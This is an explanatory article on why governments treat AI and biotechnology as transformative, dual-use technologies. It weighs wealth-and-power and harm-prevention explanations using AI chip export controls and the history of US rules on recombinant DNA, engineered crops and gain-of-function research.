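# Why governments respond to AI and biotechnology as transformative technologies, and how policymakers handle long-term consequences

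## What transformative technology and long-term consequences mean in policy

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology as special. They write national strategies for both fields, fund research in them, restrict exports of their tools and commission studies of their dangers. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) advises the US Congress. Its report *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) defines biotechnology as the design and engineering of biological systems. AI is a looser label for computing techniques that make machines behave intelligently. Most of the recent worry concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT is the familiar example.

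Scholars disagree about why governments respond to AI and biotechnology, and about whether officials can or should act on consequences that are far off or enormous. People in this debate often mean different things by the same word, especially "transformative" and "long-term".

### Transformative, general-purpose and dual-use technology

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy, security or society as a whole, rather than a single sector. Governments usually act before the change arrives, based on forecasts.

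*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) reviews four earlier definitions of "transformative AI" and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. It proposes a definition based on practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. It then divides such change into three levels by how broad and extreme it is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A minister who calls AI transformative could mean any of these, and preparing for change like that brought by electricity requires rather different policies from preparing for another industrial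 revolution.

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these criteria in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), with the steam engine and the electric motor as likely examples. The concept comes from the study of economic growth and does not address danger. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, extends the concept with the term "strategic general-purpose technology", for one that can also substantially affect national security.

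Knowledge and tools are dual use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Defining dual use research*, in The Conversation, gives the standard example of research on viruses, which helps health officials prepare for a pandemic but could also cause harm through terrorism or a laboratory accident. Read loosely, the term covers even kitchen knives, so regulators add a threshold. *Dual-Use Research of Concern*, a university guidance page from UNMC, includes the US National Institutes of Health definition, which reserves the phrase "dual use research of concern" for life-science work that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

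Electricity is one of the clearest examples of a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates its era in the United States from 1894, when it supplied roughly one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, to about 1929, when adoption levelled off. Nearly every manufacturing sector adopted it at about the same time. Electricity was transformative, but it was dual use only in the sense that almost any useful tool is. It did raise military strength, and the case study in *Engines of Power* (2021) traces part of that gain to more productive factories.

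Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not count nuclear technology as general-purpose either, because reactors make electricity and drive some ships but have had effects in only a few domains. Nuclear technology is a very clear case of dual use, and whether it is transformative depends on whether one considers reactors, which changed one industry, or bombs, which changed the security of every state.

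Gene editing is harder to classify. Its best-known tool, CRISPR, lets scientists cut and change DNA at a chosen point. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) gives CRISPR as the example of a technique with uses across medicine, agriculture and biomanufacturing, which means making products with living cells. US regulators approved the first CRISPR-based therapies, for sickle cell disease, in 2023, but gene editing is still far less widespread than electricity was in 1929. Even the commission, which has good reason to promote the field, holds that biotechnology has not yet reached its inflection point. So gene editing is clearly dual use, is expected to be transformative, and is plausibly a general-purpose technology, though most of its expected uses have yet to be realized.

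Large AI models have the stronger claim. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) examines all three marks. Estimates of AI's spread differ widely. The Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of US firms used AI in March 2026, compared with 88 percent of firms in a McKinsey survey a few months earlier, probably because McKinsey surveyed mostly large corporations and the Census Bureau mostly smaller firms. AI has also improved, with the cost of training a model of a given size halving about every eight months through 2024. The further inventions it has led to include coding assistants, robot controllers and software agents that pursue a goal over many steps. The paper adds that AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research cheaper.

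They found "suggestive evidence", and an OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, had tentatively reached the same conclusion in 2025. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that most technologies show each of the three marks to some degree, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the label. It describes a position on a scale, and AI is high on that scale.

### Why AI and biotechnology are a pair, and where they differ

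AI and biotechnology both have uses in health, farming, industry and defence, and both are advancing quickly. Leung observes that private firms and other non-state researchers now do much of the frontier work in strategic technologies that government laboratories once did, so a state that wants to steer either field must deal with researchers it does not employ.

Access has also become cheap. Sequencing a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000, according to NSCEB, and a machine that writes DNA costs tens of thousands of dollars. The cost of using AI has fallen in a similar way. Harms from either technology could also spread across borders. Travellers can carry an infection abroad, and a model that a company releases in one country can run on computers in another.

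AI and biotechnology also increasingly overlap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed officials and others who work on AI or biotechnology, partly because contrasting the two might show what is common to governing any new technology.

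AI and biotechnology differ considerably, first in what they physically require. Biotechnology needs living material, equipment and skilled people. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with the digital part of biological work, and that laboratory skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers to misuse, though some researchers think these barriers are overstated. Physical steps give a government something to inspect or license. Training a leading AI model also requires large numbers of specialised chips, which a state can count and control, but the trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost.

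Biotechnology also has older regulators than AI. In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, after colleagues had called a voluntary halt to certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They recommended matching laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) recounts how those recommendations became the basis of much regulation in the United States and elsewhere. An international treaty banning biological weapons came into force the same year. People in AI often cite Asilomar as a model, but AI has no rules dating back fifty years, and the officials who oversee it mostly work in very new bodies or in old ones whose main job is something else.

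AI has also spread quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than the personal computer had, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Electricity took 35 years to spread through American factories. AI use is shallower than the weekly total suggests, however. In a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025, cited by Baily and colleagues, 50 percent of US workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily. A gene therapy reaches patients only after years of trials. Regulators usually review biotechnology products before the public uses them, whereas AI products usually reach the public first.

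### Distant, very large and uncertain effects

A long-term consequence is an effect that people expect to occur well after the current electoral or budget cycle, often decades later. It doesn't have to be harmful or large. For example, NSCEB forecasts that by the 2040s highly accurate biosensors will monitor people's health and fitness, which would be a benefit but not a turning point for humanity.

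"Discount rate" and "short-termism" both describe how governments treat distant effects, and the two are easy to confuse. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an official appraisal reduces the value of future costs and benefits. At 3 percent, a benefit worth $1,000 in fifty years counts as about $228 today, and one in a hundred years as about $52. Short-termism is a tendency to give the future less weight than the decision-maker's own stated aims would justify. For example, a government is short-termist if it promises to protect its citizens' grandchildren but never looks past the next election. A treasury that openly uses a discount rate it can defend is not short-termist merely because distant costs and benefits then count for little.

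A consequence can be very large without being far in the future. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed as many as 100 million people by the highest estimate, about 5.4 percent of everyone then alive, and most of the deaths came within months.

The literature has two terms for harms on this scale and above. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of ruinous harm to all or a large part of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of the catastrophic ones, but they agree on little else. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found one widely used threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, another of a tenth of the world's population, and a third of a quarter. Covid-19, with 7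 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all, meets the lowest threshold on the higher count but falls far short of the second, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza also falls short of the second threshold. Sundaram and Mani identify only the Black Death and one much-contested prehistoric episode as events that reached it. Officials who disagree about whether catastrophes happen every century or almost never may simply be using different thresholds.

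Uncertainty is a separate issue, and estimates of volcanic risk show how wide it can be. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an eruption this century at 1 in 10,000. In a later paper, Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. (Mani also co-wrote the review that compares the two figures.) These estimates don't describe quite the same event, since an eruption could threaten civilisation without ending humanity's prospects, and that difference may explain much of the gap. Still, a finance minister deciding how much to worry about volcanoes has two estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,600.

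With AI, uncertainty creates a further problem because the technology changes faster than the evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

People often confuse these three properties, most commonly by treating catastrophe as "long-term". The mistake is understandable, because philosophers who worry most about extinction often argue from the interests of future generations, and Nathan and Hyams asked their interviewees about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years. But a pandemic worse than that of 1918 could begin next year, and someone who cares only about people now alive has ample reason to want a government ready for it. In that case, election cycles discourage governments from spending now on protection that may not be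 needed before the next vote, which is a somewhat different failing from indifference to the year 2100.

A government may also change its position quickly after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. This can happen even when nobody's estimate of the long-run odds has changed.

### Four levels of uptake

Governments talk about far more risks than they act on, so a comparison between countries or technologies needs some way to tell the talk from the action. Uptake here means how far a concern has entered policy. The four levels are a sorting device made for this reference and not an established measure:

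1. **Mention.** An official document or speech names the concern.
2. **Official assessment.** A public body studies the concern and reports what it found.
3. **Standing duty or institution.** A law or order obliges someone to keep working on the concern, or a permanent office exists to do so.
4. **Binding rule or dedicated budget.** People outside that office must behave differently because of the concern, or the treasury sets money aside for it.

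A hypothetical country's AI strategy includes a paragraph on the danger that people might lose control of very capable systems. A year later, its science ministry publishes a study of that danger. In the same year, the government spends heavily on a national computing centre and passes a strict law on facial recognition. This country is at level 2 on loss of control. The computing centre and the facial recognition law are serious policy, but they address other concerns, and counting them would make the government look far more worried about losing control of AI than it is. If a law required the ministry to repeat its study every two years, the country would be at level 3. If a rule meant to address loss of control required developers to pass a safety test before releasing a system, the country would be at level 4.

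The scale records a policy's form, not its effect. A binding rule can have little effect, and a good assessment can change what a whole industry does.

The grade also does not show a government's motive. NSCEB asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, chiefly to keep the United States ahead of China, but it also asked for measures to make biotechnology research safe and secure. Someone who thinks governments pursue wealth and power will see the safety measures as decoration, while someone who thinks governments try to prevent harm will see them as part of the purpose. The text alone cannot settle which of them is right. It would help to know whether officials privately believe these technologies could cause a catastrophe or regard the idea as science fiction. But even an official who fully believes a warning may have no mandate, no money and an election in eighteen months.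 The rival views differ most on whether such belief ever moves a concern from the first level to the fourth.

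## The view that governments act for wealth and power

One explanation is that governments respond to AI and biotechnology because states want wealth and power, and these technologies could make some states much richer and stronger than others. A government that expects this will subsidise the technology at home and keep it from rivals abroad, whatever its officials privately believe and even if none of them has thought about human extinction.

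The explanation also accounts for some long-term planning. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal in AI for 2030. Governments seem able to plan that far ahead when they think they are in a race, which is evidence against the view that politicians never look past the next election.

### States, firms and researchers

Leung develops this view in detail, arguing that each strategic general-purpose technology produces much the same politics because the same three actors want the same things from it. The state, meaning the national government, wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Those risks are mainly that adversaries will use the technology against the state, but she also includes accidents, which citizens expect their government to protect them from. Firms want profit. Researchers, meaning those in universities and non-profit institutions,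 want to do research, out of some mixture of curiosity, ambition and hope of money.

What each actor can do depends on research funding, the capacity to innovate, the law, and public concern. Each helps some actors and limits others.

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Growth, military leadership, lower risk | Profit | Research |
| Research funding | Resource | Resource | Constraint |
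| Capacity to innovate | Resource | Resource | Resource |
| Law and regulation | Resource | Constraint | Constraint |
| Public concern | Constraint | Constraint | Resource |

In the model, the goals stay fixed while the resources change hands over three phases. In the first, "emergence and promise", nobody knows whether the research will lead to a product, so private investors stay away and the government pays. Researchers matter a great deal because only they can make the breakthroughs.

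"Commercialisation and proliferation" begins when the first companies and a wave of patents appear. Private funding overtakes public funding, costs fall and firms start selling abroad. The armed forces take an interest, often after someone has used the technology successfully in combat. Other states build their own industries, and the leading country's advantage shrinks.

In "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms come to dominate and the state tries to regain control. A sudden event, such as a notorious accident or misuse, typically triggers this by frightening the public and giving the government a mandate to legislate. By this stage the state has fallen behind the firms in money and expertise, but it is still the only actor that can make law.

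This leaves the state and the firms in an uneasy relationship. The state buys the firms' products because its armed forces need them. It also restricts exports to keep those products from its adversaries, while the firms want to sell worldwide. Researchers have always depended on outside funding, and they lose influence as the work moves from discovery to products.

### Aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography

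Leung compared the model with the history of three technologies in the United States. Aerospace came closest to a pure contest between states. Military leadership was the priority from the start of the space race, and firms and researchers mostly went along with it. The only real dispute was over commercial satellite exports in the 1990s, which the government won because aerospace companies depended on its contracts. Even after heavy private investment, the Defense Department remained the commercial satellite industry's largest customer.

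Biotechnology began in civilian laboratories with public grants, and for decades the government mainly wanted economic growth from it. After the courts allowed patents on engineered organisms, private investment soon far exceeded public funding. Security became central only after the anthrax letters of 2001 and a series of alarming experiments that decade. Congress then restricted which foreign researchers could work with dangerous materials, and officials tightened export rules.

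The government also needed biotechnology firms to develop vaccines and drugs against biological attack, but many were reluctant. Successful biotechnology companies earned an average return of 31.8 percent in 2001, compared with 8.5 percent for major defence contractors, so a government contract looked like a poor use of good scientists' time. Officials had to adapt their purchasing rules to the industry's business practices.

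The US government failed to control the spread of strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried for years to keep it inside the United States. The agency used export controls, asked researchers to submit papers for review before publication, and lobbied for weaker technical standards. But the market was global and much of the code was public. Firms won looser export rules in the 1990s and later fended off demands that they give the government routine access to encrypted data. The government increasingly encouraged strong commercial encryption products at home.

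The broad pattern held, and Leung traces the departures from it to three omissions from the model. The first is whether a technology starts in defence or in civilian life, which decides which of the state's goals comes first. The second is how far an industry depends on the government as a customer. The third is how much a firm cares about its reputation. Apple had to worry about what its users thought of the NSA, while obscure network operators could cooperate quietly. Leung had also expected the public to punish firms for selling to the military, but this happened only in cryptography, and she concludes that the evidence on public concern is too inconsistent to support much confidence.

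The three cases support the model somewhat less than they appear to. All of them come from one country while it led the world in technology. Leung also built the model partly from intuition and refined it using these same cases, so they could hardly have refuted it. AI is a better test because the model's predictions about it came first.

### How the predictions about AI have fared

In 2019, Leung made three predictions that went against common opinion. The boldest was that the US government would restrict AI firms through export controls, when many commentators thought the firms were too big to regulate. At that point, the Commerce Department had only asked for comments, in a November 2018 notice, on possible controls over technologies ranging from neural networks to AI chips.

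She was right. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, describes controls on advanced computing that have grown since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". She also expected firms to resist, which they did, and doubted that export controls would work well on software. In January 2025 the government created a control on model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule that contained this control.

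Leung's second prediction was that AI firms would split over military work, with less visible firms serving the state and a few famous ones refusing. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Anduril, a defence start-up, then took up work on Maven. Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government agencies despite a staff protest. If anything, Leung underestimated the state's ability to attract firms, since Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons in February 2025.

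The third prediction, that AI researchers would lose influence, is harder to assess. By 2019 protests had failed at Amazon and Microsoft, which suggested that the victory over Maven was unusual. Morrison Foerster's account of the chip rules describes pressure on the administration from industry, allied governments and Congress, but none from researchers. This is weak evidence that researchers lost influence, because a law firm writing for corporate clients has little reason to look for them. Leung acknowledged that AI researchers might be an exception, since they are unusually international and many have a strong sense of mission.

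### The reasons governments give

Official strategies often refer to wealth and power. China's plan of July 2017 aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its armed forces were already building AI into unmanned aircraft and submarines. By 2019 more than two dozen countries had published national AI strategies. Leung reads these as declarations that the countries meant to invest heavily in the national interest. The US defence act for 2019 raised funding for military AI from $16 million to more than $92 million. In February 2019 an executive order made AI development a national priority, with China seen as the threat.

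Most of the countries behind these two dozen strategies had no prospect of leading the world in AI, so rivalry can't be the whole motive. Wealth explains more of their strategies than power does, because a mid-sized country that will never build the best models can still fear that its industries will fall behind.

NSCEB makes the fullest case for this view in biotechnology. The introduction to its report, *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?*, calls biotechnology "the next battlefield" of competition with China. The commission compares it to the aeroplane, which Americans invented but neglected as a weapon until the Second World War. It wants synthetic blood that needs no refrigeration, and fuel and medicine that troops could make on the spot. It also wants enzymes that extract rare earths from mining waste, because China processes up to 90 percent of the world's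 supply. The commission cites an estimate that by the end of the decade, manufacturing with living cells will have spread through industries worth nearly $30 trillion.

The commission's tone is urgent. The American Institute of Physics notes that in little more than a year the commissioners went from judging the United States ahead to judging it behind in key areas. They gave the country three years to act, according to *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Of the $15 billion they asked for, $5 billion would go towards making biology predictable enough to engineer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that more than $1 billion would go through the Pentagon for projects including engine lubricants and more powerful explosives.

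The commission attributes the same motives to China. By its account, the Chinese Communist Party has merged civilian and military research, intends to have a world-class military by 2049 and regards biotechnology as critical to that goal. The commission was describing a rival of the United States while asking Congress for money, and both are reasons to discount its account. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission also recommended that the United States work with other countries, "including China where prudent".

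Such documents are limited evidence of motives, because they show which arguments their authors expect to persuade a legislature, and those may not be the authors' own reasons. Someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics would have good reason to emphasise China when asking for money to detect them. Congress had also created the commission through a defence act and told it to study national security, so the commission was likely to conclude that biotechnology was a national security matter.

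If biotechnology offers so much wealth and power, a state that seeks both should have seized on it long ago. Yet in *Prioritize Biotechnology at the National Level*, the commission says that the US government has never treated biotechnology as a strategic sector the way it has treated AI and semiconductors, while China has done so for twenty years. After the report came out, members of Congress introduced a bill for a national biotechnology initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service. So a technology's value does not seem to be enough to make a government act unless someone also convinces it that a rival is about to get there first.

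### Export controls on AI chips

Chips are the strongest example for this view, though almost nobody expected this in 2019. Leung rated the security relevance of microprocessors as low in her list of candidate technologies. But AI made chips worth withholding, and in October 2022 the United States began trying to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could obtain for both civilian and military AI.

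In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers and set licence requirements for AI chip exports accordingly. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country.

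The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of the leading developers.

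An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share a workload. Building the chips into foreign equipment doesn't avoid it either. Operators that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips will leak from there to China. It formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

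The rule on remote access is binding, the highest level on the uptake scale, but the concern it addresses is Chinese access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gives two aims in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). They are to stop companies from getting round the existing limits and to promote American technology around the world for legitimate commerce. The press release mentions threats to national security but no danger from the technology itself, such as an accident or a loss of control, although it calls the technology "super intelligence" throughout. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

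The rule's exemptions are a better clue to motive than the press release. In the five newly listed countries, qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter reports the sale. This exemption makes sense if officials feared China, but little sense if they mainly feared what a very capable AI system might do, since an American company in Malaysia could build a dangerous system as easily as anyone else.

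Still, rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why the rule came when it did, because China was as much a rival in the spring of 2025 as in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg reported, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that the rule came after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia had drawn attention to chip exports. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

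Wealth and power are also hard to combine in a single explanation, because here they conflict. Every licence the government refuses loses an American company a sale. The government was pursuing power when it tightened controls in January 2025, wealth (or at least listening to people who were pursuing it) when it dropped them in May, and power again in November 2026. The combined explanation fits all three decisions after the fact but would not have predicted any of them, because it doesn't specify when one motive outweighs the other. Leung's history gives a partial answer. The state gets its way when an industry depends on it as a customer, and struggles when the market is global. That would suggest a long fight over chips, with more reversals.

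### Safety rules that bind a country's own firms

This view is least able to explain safety rules that burden a government's own companies and scientists. The United States has restricted funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. It has also encouraged universities to set up committees that review risky biological work. These measures grew out of a tradition of laboratory safety that goes back to the 1970s. They slow American researchers but not Chinese ones, so a government that cared only about staying ahead would not have adopted them.

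Leung can accommodate this because she lists protection from risk among the state's goals. But that concedes that states seek more than wealth and power, so her model can't be used to show that safety is a pretext.

Defenders of the stricter view can reasonably reply that safety rules can themselves protect the power of the state. An epidemic caused by a laboratory leak weakens the country where it starts. Terrorists who learn to make a pathogen may use it against the government that paid for the research. A scandal can turn voters against an industry that the state needs, and rules that reassure the public help that industry grow. Regulation also gives officials some power over companies that have grown beyond their control.

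Official documents give this view some support. The 2019 executive order that made American leadership in AI a priority also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reliable and trustworthy systems, as part of the same programme. Members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argue that the best defence against biological weapons is to master biotechnology, so they treat even preventing a plague as a reason to outcompete other countries.

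The reply can explain policies that look like self-denial. The United States has renounced biological weapons and, according to the commission, will not develop them although other countries do. The Soviet Union was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987, twelve years after the treaty against such weapons came into force. Almost anyone could afford biological weapons, so a country with the world's most expensive armed forces has good reason to want them banned. In 1999 a US defence agency built a small plant capable of producing them, at a cost of $1.6 million, a figure that Leung cites.

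This argument is flexible enough to explain nearly any rule. If a government deregulates, it wants growth, and if it regulates, it wants stability. The view is worth testing only if it rules something out. The most natural candidate is a costly safety rule that a government keeps on its own leading firms after its rivals have refused to adopt one. A state that slows down alone bears the full loss of advantage but gets only part of the benefit, since a disaster that begins in a rival's laboratory can still reach it. If the wealth-and-power view is right, governments will act readily against risks from terrorists, foreign armies and accidents at home, but will hold back where safety would mean losing the lead, however large the danger.

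## The view that governments act to prevent harm

A simpler explanation is that governments restrict technologies to prevent them from hurting people, whether or not rival countries do the same. If this is right, rules should tighten as evidence of danger grows and loosen as it weakens, and they should apply to a country's own scientists as well as its enemies. Biotechnology is the best test case because American officials have been writing, dropping and rewriting rules for it since the 1970s.

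The record is also relevant to how far ahead officials look. A rule to prevent a laboratory leak that might happen next week responds to danger, but officials could adopt it without any interest in the long term.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that an escaped bacterium could spread cancer, and Berg shelved the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, writing for a National Academy of Sciences committee, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments the group thought riskiest until someone had assessed the hazards.

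The letter was not binding, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In it, the researchers also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to consider writing guidelines. So they were asking for regulation, though from their funder rather than from Congress.

The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced the pause with containment in proportion to risk. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, but they invited lawyers, who told the participants that they could be liable if anyone got hurt. Most of the discussion concerned risks to laboratory workers and people living nearby. Some participants also had a longer-term fear, that organisms could not be recovered once they escaped, but the remedy was still containment.

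NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for some work and ruled out a few experiments, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, so a company spending its own money could ignore them. The system still works roughly this way. NIH (2026), which compares the old rules with a proposed replacement, describes the guidelines as "a term and condition of award".

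The first recombinant DNA rules to bind private as well as public laboratories were local. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, halted the riskier experiments in the city and appointed a panel of residents, most without scientific training, to study them. The panel concluded that the work could go ahead with safeguards, and in early 1977 the council made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in Cambridge.

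In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research nationwide. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to do so. That June, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not cause an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it. By the autumn Kennedy had stopped pushing for the commission, and none of the bills became law. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines for the research in 1978 and within a few years had exempted most routine experiments.

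The harm-prevention view fits this episode well, since support for a law fell as the estimated danger fell. But biologists had also lobbied hard against the bills, and Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, had opened in 1976. The view that governments pursue wealth would have predicted the same result.

### Crops and microbes outside the laboratory

By the 1980s companies and universities wanted to take engineered organisms outdoors, which raised a different fear, that a modified microbe or plant would spread and damage farms or wild land. In 1984, after the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, a federal judge blocked a University of California field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The judge held that NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects.

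In 1986 the Reagan administration issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among three existing regulators. The Food and Drug Administration regulated food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture regulated plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and many microbes. Officials had decided that genetic engineering posed no new kind of danger, so existing laws were enough. Because those laws applied to anyone selling a product, the framework covered private companies in a way the NIH guidelines never had. Its drafters said openly that they also wanted to avoid holding back a young industry.

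European governments had much the same scientific evidence but wrote stricter rules. Two European Community directives of 1990 required review whenever genetic engineering was used, whatever the product. A new directive in 2001 required applicants to assess both immediate and delayed effects, consider "cumulative long-term effects", and monitor a product after it went on sale. Each approval lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal.

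Danger alone can't explain why Europe went further than the United States, since engineered crops were presumably about as safe in both places. European law gave more weight to precaution. The 1996 panic over mad cow disease, though unrelated to genetic engineering, had also badly damaged European voters' trust in the officials who said that food was safe. From the late 1990s until 2004, the European Union approved almost no new engineered crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of such crops, brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization and won much of it in 2006.

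Governments regulated the same technology lightly where they trusted existing regulators and strictly where voters did not trust them. Estimated danger seems to explain why governments made rules in both cases, but it does not explain how strict the rules were.

### Engineered pathogens, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread between people. The teams, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic. Their critics feared that a laboratory accident, or someone copying the published method, would start one.

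A federal advisory board first asked the journals to withhold details, then reversed its recommendation. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they later extended to about a year. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions to review their own work in the same way.

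Accidents in the summer of 2014 led to the next rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a requirement that experts review any project likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen before it was funded. Very few projects went through that review.

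The covid-19 pandemic made gain-of-function experiments a political issue, because some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In 2024 the Biden administration merged and widened the earlier policies on this research, and the new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy.

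The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and restricts research according to a list of outcomes instead of a list of pathogens. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment on any biological agent if the experiment is meant to produce one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and serious consequences for society could follow. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct agent.

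Work that could have such a result may go ahead only after an independent review body has confirmed that it stays within the permitted limits. A researcher who finds that a project has unexpectedly exceeded those limits must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates these rules can lose federal funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years.

These requirements apply to people who receive federal money for the life sciences. An institution that takes such money must also report any dangerous gain-of-function work it funds privately. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow them, and the policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

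Many scientists dislike the result. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an account of the dispute on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which is an odd place to start if the aim is to prevent the next pandemic, because the disease spreads slowly and responds to drugs.

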